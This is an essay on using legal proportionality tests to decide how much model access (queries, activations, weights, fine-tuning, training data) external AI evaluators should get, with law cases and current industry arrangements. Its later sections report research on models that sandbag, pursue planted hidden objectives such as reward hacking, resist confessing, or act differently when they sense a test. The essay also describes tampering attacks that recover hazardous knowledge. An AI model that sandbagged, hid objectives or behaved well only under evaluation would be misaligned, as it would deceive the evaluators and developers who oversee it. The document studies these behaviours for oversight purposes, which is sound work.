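# Using legal proportionality tests to decide how much model access external evaluators get

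## What evaluators ask for and what the proportionality test is

External evaluators are people or bodies outside an AI company that test or audit its models. They range from small non-profits to government institutes, and most of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Developers, the companies that build these models, keep most of the inner workings secret, so evaluators have to ask for access, and the two often disagree about how much to give. Courts face a similar disagreement when a public authority wants to search a home or copy a firm's files. In much of the world they settle it with the proportionality test, a sequence of four questions about what an intrusion is for, whether it works, whether a milder one would be enough, and whether its benefits justify the harm it does.

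One dispute over access concerns activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes an input. In January 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, two early versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no gross misbehaviour, but the model wrote so often about seeming to be in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without many more experiments. That account comes from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, which Ivanov quoted on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's own staff also suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and watched how its behaviour changed. Ivanov guessed that Apollo lacked the access to do this.

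In May 2026, Apollo Research argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* that developers should give evaluators activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms in them. Developers more often offer a query interface, through which the evaluator sends text and reads the reply. Apollo objects that evaluators cannot tell from replies alone whether a model is well behaved or only behaves well when tested. A developer can answer that activations help outsiders copy a very valuable product, and both points can be true.

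### What there is to see

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement and can alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is a small amount of further training on new examples. An evaluator might fine-tune a model on a few harmful answers to see whether an ability the developer tried to train away comes back.

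Unlike the weights, a model's activations change with every input. An evaluator who can read activations can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from them. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. Queries may turn up examples of tailoring. If they don't, that is some evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers in this way, but it is better evidence if no probe can predict from the activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. An evaluator who is also allowed to change activations can steer the model, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Opus 4.6.

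A gradient measures how much a score would change if a number in the input or the model increased slightly. The score can be whatever the evaluator cares about, such as how likely the model is to begin complying with a forbidden request. Evaluators can use the gradient to search for an input that defeats the safeguards instead of guessing at one. This is harder with text because words can't be changed by small amounts, but researchers have workable approximations.

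Token probabilities concern the output. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, or logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous yes-or-no question one time in a hundred. An evaluator who can only query the model could ask 1,000 times and get about ten yeses. The standard error would be √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or roughly 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate might be from about 0.4 to 1.6 per cent. An evaluator who sees the token probabilities can read the rate from a single query. This advantage shrinks for long answers, because a model can word the same answer in too many ways for the evaluator to add up all their probabilities.

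Training data is the text and other material that the model learned from, and it is separate from the model itself. An evaluator who has this data can check whether the developer's filters let dangerous material through, or whether the data included the questions from a test that the model passed.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) shaped the current debate over how much access evaluators need. They took three terms from software testing. Black-box access allows only queries. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the freedom to fine-tune. They added a fourth term, outside-the-box access, for training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. They mainly argued that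 an auditor with only queries can show that a failure exists but can hardly show that none does. Industry had argued for less access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, though Casper and colleagues noted that it gave no evidence for this.

There are better arguments for modest access than Google's. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and describes its advantages: the results reflect how the system would behave in use, the method works with any architecture, and it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues concluded that audits should come with more access when people want more scrutiny, and the other paper ends its argument with the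 question of which contexts need stronger access. Neither paper explains how to decide when more access is needed.

Papers also define the labels differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box. That paper classes the raw chain of thought, the unedited working that many models write out before they answer, as black-box access, while *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classes it as grey-box. Readers therefore learn rather little when an evaluator reports "grey-box access", and parties to a dispute do better to name the specific access they want.

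### Depth and mode

Depth of access is what the evaluator can see or change. Mode of access is how the developer provides it, whether through a remote interface, on the developer's premises, inside secure hardware, or by handing over a copy of the model. People often confuse the two, for example by assuming that an evaluator can study activations only if the developer sends them the weights.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give evaluators white-box access without handing over the weights. A developer can build an interface that runs whatever white-box computation the evaluator requests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It can also give the evaluator a mock model to study freely, then run the finished tests on the real one. Or it can bring evaluators into a secure room on site, as nuclear inspectors visit the plants they inspect. None of these methods fully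 protects the weights. An outsider who receives the products of weights and activations may be able to reconstruct the weights, though a small sample of the weights themselves probably reveals little.

Evaluators can also work inside a developer's offices and still have little access to a model's internals. In November 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce agreed to put staff in OpenAI's offices for six weeks. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will query a handful of models, read raw chains of thought and review internal evaluations and transcripts. The terms mention neither activations nor weights.

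For Apollo's request the distinction matters a good deal. Apollo wants depth, and much of what a developer fears comes from mode.

### What evaluators get at present

At the start of 2026, external evaluators usually got little access to models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, described current practice as mostly the access that the public has, plus a few deeper pilots. One-off contracts governed the deeper access, and outsiders rarely saw their terms. Charnock and colleagues found that when developers gave evaluators access before release, they often allowed only queries, sometimes with the chain of thought, and they allowed days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

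Evaluators' access has since expanded, though unevenly. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought and a wide range of unpublished information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that any of the companies could leave silently before approving the release of its information. In September, leaders of frontier companies committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems, staff and documents, which GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls embedded assessments. Anthropic began to give a METR team such access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially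 sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators who report their conclusions.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting model internals. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Goodfire's part comes closest to what Apollo asked for in May, since its researchers will analyse model internals, but the findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,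 thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

Access can also shrink. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the AI Security Institute would not get the two companies' new models to test.

In these voluntary arrangements, the developer decides how much access to give. Transluce may ask for more as it goes along, and OpenAI chooses whether to agree. Transluce can appeal a refusal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. This appeal process is more open than most evaluators have had, but Transluce's account of the terms doesn't include a standard for deciding appeals. Casper and colleagues wanted a process for adjudicating contested requests. Brundage and colleagues want access "proportional" to the scope of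 an audit and the assurance it is meant to give, though lawyers use that word more precisely.

### The four steps

If the police want to search a whole house for one forged will, a court that applies the proportionality test goes through four steps.

1. *Legitimate aim*: the authority must pursue a purpose that the law allows, so the police may look for evidence of forgery but may not search in order to humiliate the owner.
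2. *Suitability*: the measure must contribute to the aim, and a search of the house contributes nothing if the will is in a solicitor's safe across town.
3. *Necessity*: there must be no less intrusive measure that would serve the aim equally well, so if the police know that the owner keeps all legal papers in one desk, they must search the desk and leave the bedrooms alone.
4. *Balancing*, also known as proportionality in the strict sense: the gain must justify the burden, so the police may not take up the floorboards to find a parking receipt even if they have no gentler way to get it.

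A measure must pass every step, so a court that finds it unsuitable never reaches the balancing step. Suitability and necessity depend largely on facts, such as where the will is. Balancing requires a judgement about how much a forged will matters compared with an undisturbed home, which facts alone cannot settle.

Apollo's aim is to learn whether a model behaves well only when it is being tested. Access to the model's activations is suitable if they carry that information, and necessary if neither queries nor a tightly controlled view of the activations would reveal as much. Balancing means weighing what Apollo would learn against the risk of theft and the staff time required. Courts use the test to protect private parties from public power, as in the house search, but most access disputes involve no public power because a developer simply declines the request. The clearest exception is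 in the EU, where the European Commission has been able to demand access to models since August 2026. Where no authority has such a power, the test is a borrowed way of reasoning, and nobody has to follow the result.

### Where the test comes from

The proportionality test began as a limit on the police. Prussia's General Law Code of 1794 empowered them to take the measures necessary for public order, and in the late nineteenth century Prussia's highest administrative court interpreted "necessary" to mean that a police order could go no further than the danger required. In 1958 West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court began applying the same limit to legislation. In its Pharmacy judgment that year, it struck down a Bavarian restriction on opening new pharmacies, reasoning that the state could protect public health by less restrictive means.

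Canada's Supreme Court gave the test its best-known common-law form in *R v Oakes* (1986). The police had caught David Oakes with vials of hashish oil, and a statute required courts to presume that anyone possessing a narcotic meant to sell it unless they proved otherwise. The court found no rational connection between possessing a small quantity and trafficking, so it struck down the presumption.

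In the EU, Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, requires every limit on a Charter right to be proportionate. Those rights include property and the freedom to conduct a business, which a developer would be likely to invoke. British courts now tend to cite *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), in which the Supreme Court quashed an order shutting an Iranian bank out of the UK's financial markets. Lord Reed, who dissented from that result, wrote the most quoted version of the four questions. His wording of necessity is looser than the German one because the milder measure need not work equally well, so long as it does not compromise the aim unacceptably.

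The judges decided *Oakes* on a question of evidence, namely what a small quantity of a drug shows about its owner's plans, so they did not have to weigh liberty against the suppression of drug dealing. Evidence might also settle a dispute over access to activations, if it showed that activations reveal nothing that queries miss, or that a controlled interface reveals as much as a copy of the weights. Otherwise, the parties still have to decide how much risk the added knowledge justifies, which is what Apollo and the developers were arguing about before anyone mentioned a legal test. This raises the question of which of the four steps can settle an access dispute and which only restate it.

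## The aim of an evaluation and who must justify the access

Few measures fail the legitimate-aim step, because almost any authority can name a respectable purpose. The step still matters for model access, since whoever words the aim strongly influences the outcome of the later steps.

### How to word an aim

Canada's Supreme Court faced this problem in *RJR-MacDonald v Canada* (1995), when tobacco companies challenged a ban on advertising. The government said the ban protected Canadians from the health risks of tobacco. Justice McLachlin thought this aim too broad. The ban could only stop advertisements from persuading people to smoke, so she thought the court should test it against that narrower aim. If the aim is as broad as public health, nearly any restriction looks worthwhile, and milder ones look inadequate because they leave some harm in place.

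The aim "assess safety" has the same effect on a request for model access. If an evaluator with that aim asks for the weights, the activations and the training data, each could reveal something about safety, so each is suitable. The developer can't offer a milder alternative that works equally well, because an evaluator who sees less will learn a little less about safety. Only balancing could then limit the request, and at that stage the evaluator can cite the whole value of safe AI in its favor.

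Suppose the evaluator wants to find out whether the model can help someone exploit software flaws. It needs a version of the model that will attempt the task, some flawed programs, and enough computing power to let the model try properly. Then it can count the flaws the model exploits. The evaluator doesn't need the training data, because if it worries that the model has memorised the answers, it can use flaws discovered after the developer collected that data. Activations become relevant only if someone suspects that the model is underperforming on purpose.

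A developer can also word the aim to suit itself. The aim "find out what a member of the public could do with this model" makes query access sufficient by definition, though it sounds reasonable. It also leaves out a thief who steals the weights and strips out the safeguards. It helps to ask which findings would change a decision. An aim such as assessing "safety" is too vague for this, because no finding would complete the assessment. But if the developer would delay release once the model exploited a certain number of flaws, the parties can work out what access evaluators need to determine whether it reaches that number.

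Evaluators with narrow aims may miss problems nobody thought to look for. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that evaluators need a "searching attitude" and should behave more like scientists than auditors. They cited Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. Their argument is a good reason for open-ended testing, but not necessarily for deep access from the start. An evaluator can explore with queries and ask for more access when something odd turns up. That approach works worst for a model that behaves well only in tests, because queries may never reveal anything odd.

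An evaluator that has to explain its aim in detail may also give away its test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) pointed out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have information to protect, since a developer that knows the questions or the scoring method can train a model to pass. Evaluators should therefore have to name the risk and the access they want, but not disclose the test items. This is compatible with Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission may evaluate models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and must give its purpose and reasons when it requests access.

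### Four aims and what each requires

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict between developers and evaluators with two sets. Let *P* be everything that the developer wants to keep private and *R* everything that the evaluator requires. They have a problem only if the sets overlap:

*P* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅

*R* depends on the evaluation's aim, while *P* changes little from one evaluation to the next and usually includes the weights, architecture, training methods and data.

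| Aim | What the evaluator mainly needs | What the aim alone does not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Measure dangerous capabilities | A version without safeguards, or permission to fine-tune | The full training data |
| Look for hidden objectives | Activations, and perhaps permission to change them | A copy of the weights |
| Check the developer's own commitments | Internal test results, records, and proof of which version the developer tested | Activations or weights |
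| Check copyright compliance | Searches of the training data | The model's internals |

One of these aims, measuring dangerous capabilities, calls for quite risky access. A released model has been trained to refuse many harmful requests, so an evaluator who queries it may learn how well it refuses rather than what it can do. Bucknall and colleagues therefore recommend access to a version without this safety training, and note that evaluators can compare the two versions to see how well the safeguards work. Developers have a reason to limit access to such a version, because anyone who obtained it could use it for harm.

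Apollo asks for activations so that it can search for hidden objectives. An interface can supply activations, so this aim doesn't by itself justify handing over the weights.

An evaluator who checks a developer's commitments mostly needs documents. Developers often promise not to release or scale up models beyond a certain level of risk until their protections improve, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted outsiders to check that developers keep these promises. California can now enforce some of them under SB 53, a 2025 law that lets the state seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. Evaluators also need to know that they tested the right model, since a developer could give them one version and its customers another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing else about the model.

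An evaluator checking for copyright violations might only need to ask whether a dataset contains a particular book. Bucknall and colleagues think such queries could help with this but would probably not be enough for a broad search for harmful content. The same evaluator could therefore deserve search access to the dataset for one purpose and the files themselves for another. Bucknall and colleagues also observe that developers may hide their data to avoid copyright liability. That motive should count for very little against a request to check whether the developer broke copyright law.

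### Whether access or secrecy is the intrusion

So far the evaluator has had to justify access, which assumes that access is the intrusion. Courts usually make the same assumption. Once a company shows that an authority has interfered with its rights, the authority has to justify the interference. If the Commission demanded a model's activations, the developer could invoke its property rights, its trade secrets and its freedom to conduct a business. It might also object on security grounds, since details of a model's safeguards can help people get around them.

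People exposed to a model's risks could argue that the developer's secrecy, rather than the evaluators' access, is the intrusion, and that the developer must therefore justify refusing access. For example, if a model can help criminals attack a hospital's computers, its developer is imposing a risk on the patients while withholding the information they would need to judge it.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted something close to this in *Guerra v Italy* (1998). Forty women lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory where an explosion in 1976 had put 150 people in hospital. The court held that Italy had violated their right to respect for private and family life by failing to give them essential information about the risks. But the duty fell on Italy, not the factory. People who feared an AI model would likewise have a claim against their government. If the government then demanded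 information from the developer, the developer could invoke its own rights again. People worried about a model would also find it harder to prove the danger than people who had already lived through an explosion.

The necessity test requires different things depending on whether a court treats access or secrecy as the intrusion. If access is the intrusion, the court looks for the least access that would serve the evaluator equally well. If secrecy is the intrusion, it looks for the least secrecy that would protect the developer equally well. Suppose the evaluator could learn all it needs from queries, and a secure interface would let it read activations at no risk or cost to the developer. A court that applied the test correctly would allow only queries if it treated access as the intrusion, but would order the interface if it treated secrecy as the intrusion.

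The baseline also decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. Let *p* be the probability that activations would reveal something important that queries miss, and suppose that whoever bears the burden of proof must establish their case with probability *s*. An evaluator with the burden needs *p* ≥ *s*. A developer with the burden needs 1 − *p* ≥ *s*. The burden alone therefore settles every case in which

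1 − *s* < *p* < *s*

If *s* is 0.5, this range is empty and the burden decides only exact ties. If *s* is 0.75, the range covers probabilities between 25 and 75 per cent. Who has to supply the proof therefore matters more when judges demand more convincing proof, though they don't put numbers on the standard like this.

An evaluator will struggle to show what activations would reveal before seeing any, and only the developer can say what an interface would cost to build. In *RJR-MacDonald*, the Canadian government similarly held evidence that the other side couldn't see. It had commissioned research on alternatives to a total advertising ban and refused to disclose it, and McLachlin found it hard not to infer that the results hurt the government's case. A fair rule for model access would have the evaluator explain why the access bears on its aim and the developer document the costs and risks.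 A developer that withheld its evidence would lose on that point. This division of the burden seems the best available answer to the baseline problem, but it rests on a view about fairness that the four steps don't contain.

### Practical concordance

German constitutional law has a method that treats neither side as the intruder. Konrad Hesse, a scholar who later became a judge on the Federal Constitutional Court, argued in a 1967 textbook that when two constitutional values conflict, judges should limit both only as much as the conflict requires, so that each keeps as much effect as possible. He called this practical concordance. He explained that it lets the court adjust both sides, whereas the usual proportionality test keeps the aim fixed and lets the court adjust only the means.

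In a dispute over activations, a court following Hesse might leave the weights on the developer's servers, let the evaluator study activations through an interface, and let the evaluator publish conclusions but not raw data. It would reject the developer's refusal to give any access if the interface were safe, and the evaluator's demand for the weights if the interface revealed as much as the weights would. This approach is better than starting from one side's rights.

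Practical concordance doesn't remove the asymmetry. It needs a constitutional value on each side, and Apollo has no constitutional right to study Anthropic's model. It also leaves open where to stop when each increase in access gives the evaluator a bit more information but also burdens the developer a bit more. In 1995 Germany's Constitutional Court invoked practical concordance when it struck down a Bavarian rule that required a cross in every classroom of the state's primary schools. Three of the eight judges dissented, partly because they thought the burden on non-Christian pupils was slight.

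The developer still holds the model while the parties dispute access. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that whoever controls access has a de facto veto over scrutiny. This remains true when a court treats both sides' interests as equal in principle.

### Where the test binds

The EU's Charter binds its institutions, and it binds member states when they implement EU law. A developer could therefore argue in the EU's courts that the Commission had demanded too much access. The Commission can also get access by agreement. On 1 June 2026, two months before its power to demand access took effect, it confirmed that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

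The 46 states bound by the European Convention on Human Rights owe companies a similar duty, because the Convention protects companies' property too. It also forbids governments from restricting rights for a hidden purpose, but such a purpose is hard to prove. In 2011 the oil company Yukos persuaded the European Court of Human Rights that Russia had enforced tax debts against it disproportionately, but the court did not accept that Russia's real aim was to destroy the company and take its assets.

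In the UK, the Human Rights Act 1998 requires public authorities, including the AI Security Institute, to respect Convention rights. But the institute tests models by agreement with their developers, so developers have little to challenge.

The test mostly doesn't apply to contracts between developers and private evaluators. German judges have interpreted private law in light of constitutional rights since 1958. This might affect how they read a vague clause, but an evaluator could hardly use it to get access that the contract doesn't provide. The parties can bind themselves to the test by writing its steps into the contract. For example, OpenAI and Transluce already have an appeal process and could add a duty to state the aim of each request and the reasons for each refusal.

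### The voluntary framework in the United States

American courts mostly apply levels of scrutiny that depend on the right at stake, and have no general four-step test. The federal arrangement for access to models is also officially voluntary. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its aim is fairly narrow. Agencies must develop a classified process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as covered. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners.

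The order calls for confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections, but it doesn't specify whether "access" means queries or something much deeper. It also rules out mandatory licensing and creates no rights enforceable in court.

Most details remain secret. Officials finished a seven-page framework dated 31 July, and on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to give it to Protect Democracy, a non-profit that had sued for it. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld all 60 pages it found, citing national security among other grounds. One of the few reported details is an exemption for lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026).

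Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites two events after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both events concern release rather than testing, so they don't show that the government has forced anyone to provide access. But a developer that fears a blocked release has good reason to offer whatever access officials want.

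In September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies also signed an accord that covers audits, internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It too is voluntary, and CBS News quoted a description of it as "morally binding" (*Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*).

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, also worries that officials could use their influence over releases to punish companies they dislike. The legitimate-aim step exists to stop that kind of abuse. In the US, a developer would have to rely on other law, such as the First Amendment's protection against retaliation for speech. While the framework stays secret, outsiders can't check whether its aim is still as narrow as the one in the June order.

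## The suitability step and what deeper access reveals

Once the parties have agreed on a narrow aim, the suitability step is to determine whether a given kind of access would help an evaluator achieve it. Researchers can test this by planting a flaw in a model, letting investigators examine the model with different levels of access, and counting how often each investigator finds the flaw. The experimental evidence so far is much stronger for some kinds of access than for others.

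### When an evaluation is informative enough

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, held a series of workshops on how proportionality applies to evaluations of AI risk. In February 2026, members of its staff and outside researchers, all writing in a personal capacity, published the results in *Science* as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026). They call an evaluation suitable if it contributes "consistently and systematically" to assessing a risk and reaches a minimum level of effectiveness. They measure effectiveness by informational value, meaning how much one can learn about the risk from the evaluation.

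They give four criteria for judging this. An evaluation is *realistic* if it reflects the conditions in which harm would occur, so a hacking test should include noisy inputs and incomplete information. It is *sensitive* if it can detect meaningful changes in performance, which is impossible when every model passes or every model fails. It is *specific* if it measures the relevant risk rather than general ability. It is *rigorous* if it follows measurement science and so gives valid and reliable results.

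Mougan and colleagues write about which evaluations a regulator may require developers to carry out, and mention access to sensitive parts of a model only as an example of a burden. Their criteria have to be extended to cover access, because access provides information only when someone uses it to run a test. The natural extension is that access is suitable if it lets an evaluator run a test that meets the criteria better than any test possible without it. For example, fine-tuning might make a test more sensitive by exposing an ability that would otherwise stay hidden.

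Most courts accept a measure as suitable if it makes even a partial contribution to its aim. Mougan and colleagues instead want a minimum level of effectiveness, and they list where to set it among the unsolved research problems. The choice matters because several of the experiments found gains that were real but small or inconsistent.

### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and failed to find it.

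The game is limited evidence for white-box access, because the winning teams also had the training data, which may have been more important. The researchers planted the objective partly by training the model on documents that described it, so a team with the data could search for suspicious passages and read about the objective. A developer worried about an objective nobody planted will have no such documents for an evaluator to find. Winning teams also used tools for reading activations, but the game doesn't show how they would have done with those tools alone. Only one team was limited to queries, so its failure might partly reflect the team rather than its access.

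Human players can't replay a game like this once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an AI investigator. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

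The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It examined every model 16 times with each tool and finished each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, and none of them used the model's internals. One lets the investigator write the first words of the model's reply. Another has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and the third has it write the user's next message instead of its own. Each worked well only when a second AI model produced many varied prompts for it. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat. Sheshadri and colleagues class all three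 as black-box tools, although an ordinary chat window offers none of them.

Tools that read or changed activations did much worse. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They changed success by less than one percentage point in a second group and reduced it by 3.5 and 3.8 points in the other two. The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Steering the models towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3 per cent, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

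Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a case where reading activations helped a lot. With chat alone, the investigator discovered in 1 of 16 attempts that one model was sceptical of AI regulation. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into interpretable features, raised this to 8, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, no tool for reading internals helped, while having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

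These success rates also indicate how much comfort an evaluator should take from finding nothing. Suppose the evaluator starts with a probability *π* that a model has a hidden behaviour, detects such behaviours with probability *t*, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining probability is

*π*(1 − *t*) / (*π*(1 − *t*) + 1 − *π*)

If *π* is 10 per cent, an investigation by chat alone lowers it to 6.7 per cent, and one with the best tool lowers it to 4.5 per cent. For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, it falls only to about 8 per cent. These figures overstate the reduction, because an evaluator of a real model wouldn't know which of ten guesses was right. The benchmark also can't measure false alarms, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour.

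Activations may still be useful despite this evidence. The investigator often used its tools badly. In one case the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, a topic closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have pursued the topic. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. This comparison also requires access to an earlier version of the model.

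However, reading internals helped in only one group of 14 models, and the researchers had developed their tools partly on 6 of them, so the gain may be inflated. The model in the 2025 game had also learned its objective from documents, and AuditBench suggests that such training makes a model easier to audit.

If the aim is to find odd behaviour that a model shows in ordinary conversation, I expect a lenient court would accept activations as suitable, since they helped with a quarter of the models. They fail the stricter test because they didn't help consistently. A request for the weights fails too if the evaluator wants them only for running these tools.

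### Abilities that a model hides or has supposedly lost

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in tests, is harder to detect than an odd habit because the evidence looks like ordinary failure. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators would notice it. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that were honest, and a second team had to tell them apart. For the first 160 person-hours, the second team could read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes on activations. For another 80 hours, it could also fine-tune the models.

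In the first phase, the team judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only one it was confident was fit to deploy was a sandbagger. Once it could fine-tune the models, it judged two correctly, which is still slightly worse than tossing a coin. It reversed its verdict on three models, correcting two mistakes and making a new one. It also had more time, so fine-tuning may not account for all of the improvement.

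The probes correctly flagged the sandbagger that the team wanted to deploy, giving it high deception scores across many tests. But they also reacted to harmless quirks of style in other models, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. In Mougan and colleagues' terms, the probes were fairly sensitive but not rigorous. Activations held useful information that the evaluators couldn't yet use with confidence.

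Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test brought out the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also raised some honest models' scores, by 10 percentage points in one case, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator measuring a dangerous ability mainly needs to know how well the model can do, and may not need that proof. Fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the model's ability than a low score obtained without it.

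The estimate can be too high. On a hacking test, fine-tuning raised one sandbagger's score by about 35 points, although the model had been hiding only about 13 points. The researchers learned this after the game, because the team had run out of time before it could fine-tune any model on that test. That supports Charnock and colleagues, who treat the time allowed as a separate part of access. The experiment also had only one team of detectors. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that sandbag for their own reasons may resist fine-tuning better than models trained to sandbag.

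Developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge from models, and evaluators need to know whether the removal worked. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined 65 versions of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, after applying methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds that changed the model's weights or internal computations.

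The original model answered 70 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The method that best removed the knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities reduced the score to 26 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28 per cent, but the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66 per cent. An evaluator limited to queries could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone, when the method had mostly hidden it.

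This pattern held in 64 of the 65 versions, where fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the AI Security Institute in 60 of the 65, although most of the researchers had no access to that attack. Adding attacks on the internals also improved predictions of how well the worst prompt attack would work. The correlation between predictions and results rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Squaring these correlations shows that the share of variation the predictions account for rose from about 59 to 69 per cent.

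I find this the strongest evidence for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite it to show that access to activations makes tests more robust, but fine-tuning produced the most striking results, so the evidence best supports fine-tuning access. The experiment also used only one small model, now far behind the frontier. The meaning of the results depends on the threat. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them, an attacker can fine-tune the model and will recover what the evaluator recovered. If users can only query the model through an interface, fine-tuning overstates what they could do. Che and colleagues defend such overestimates by comparison with buildings, which engineers design to bear several times the expected load.

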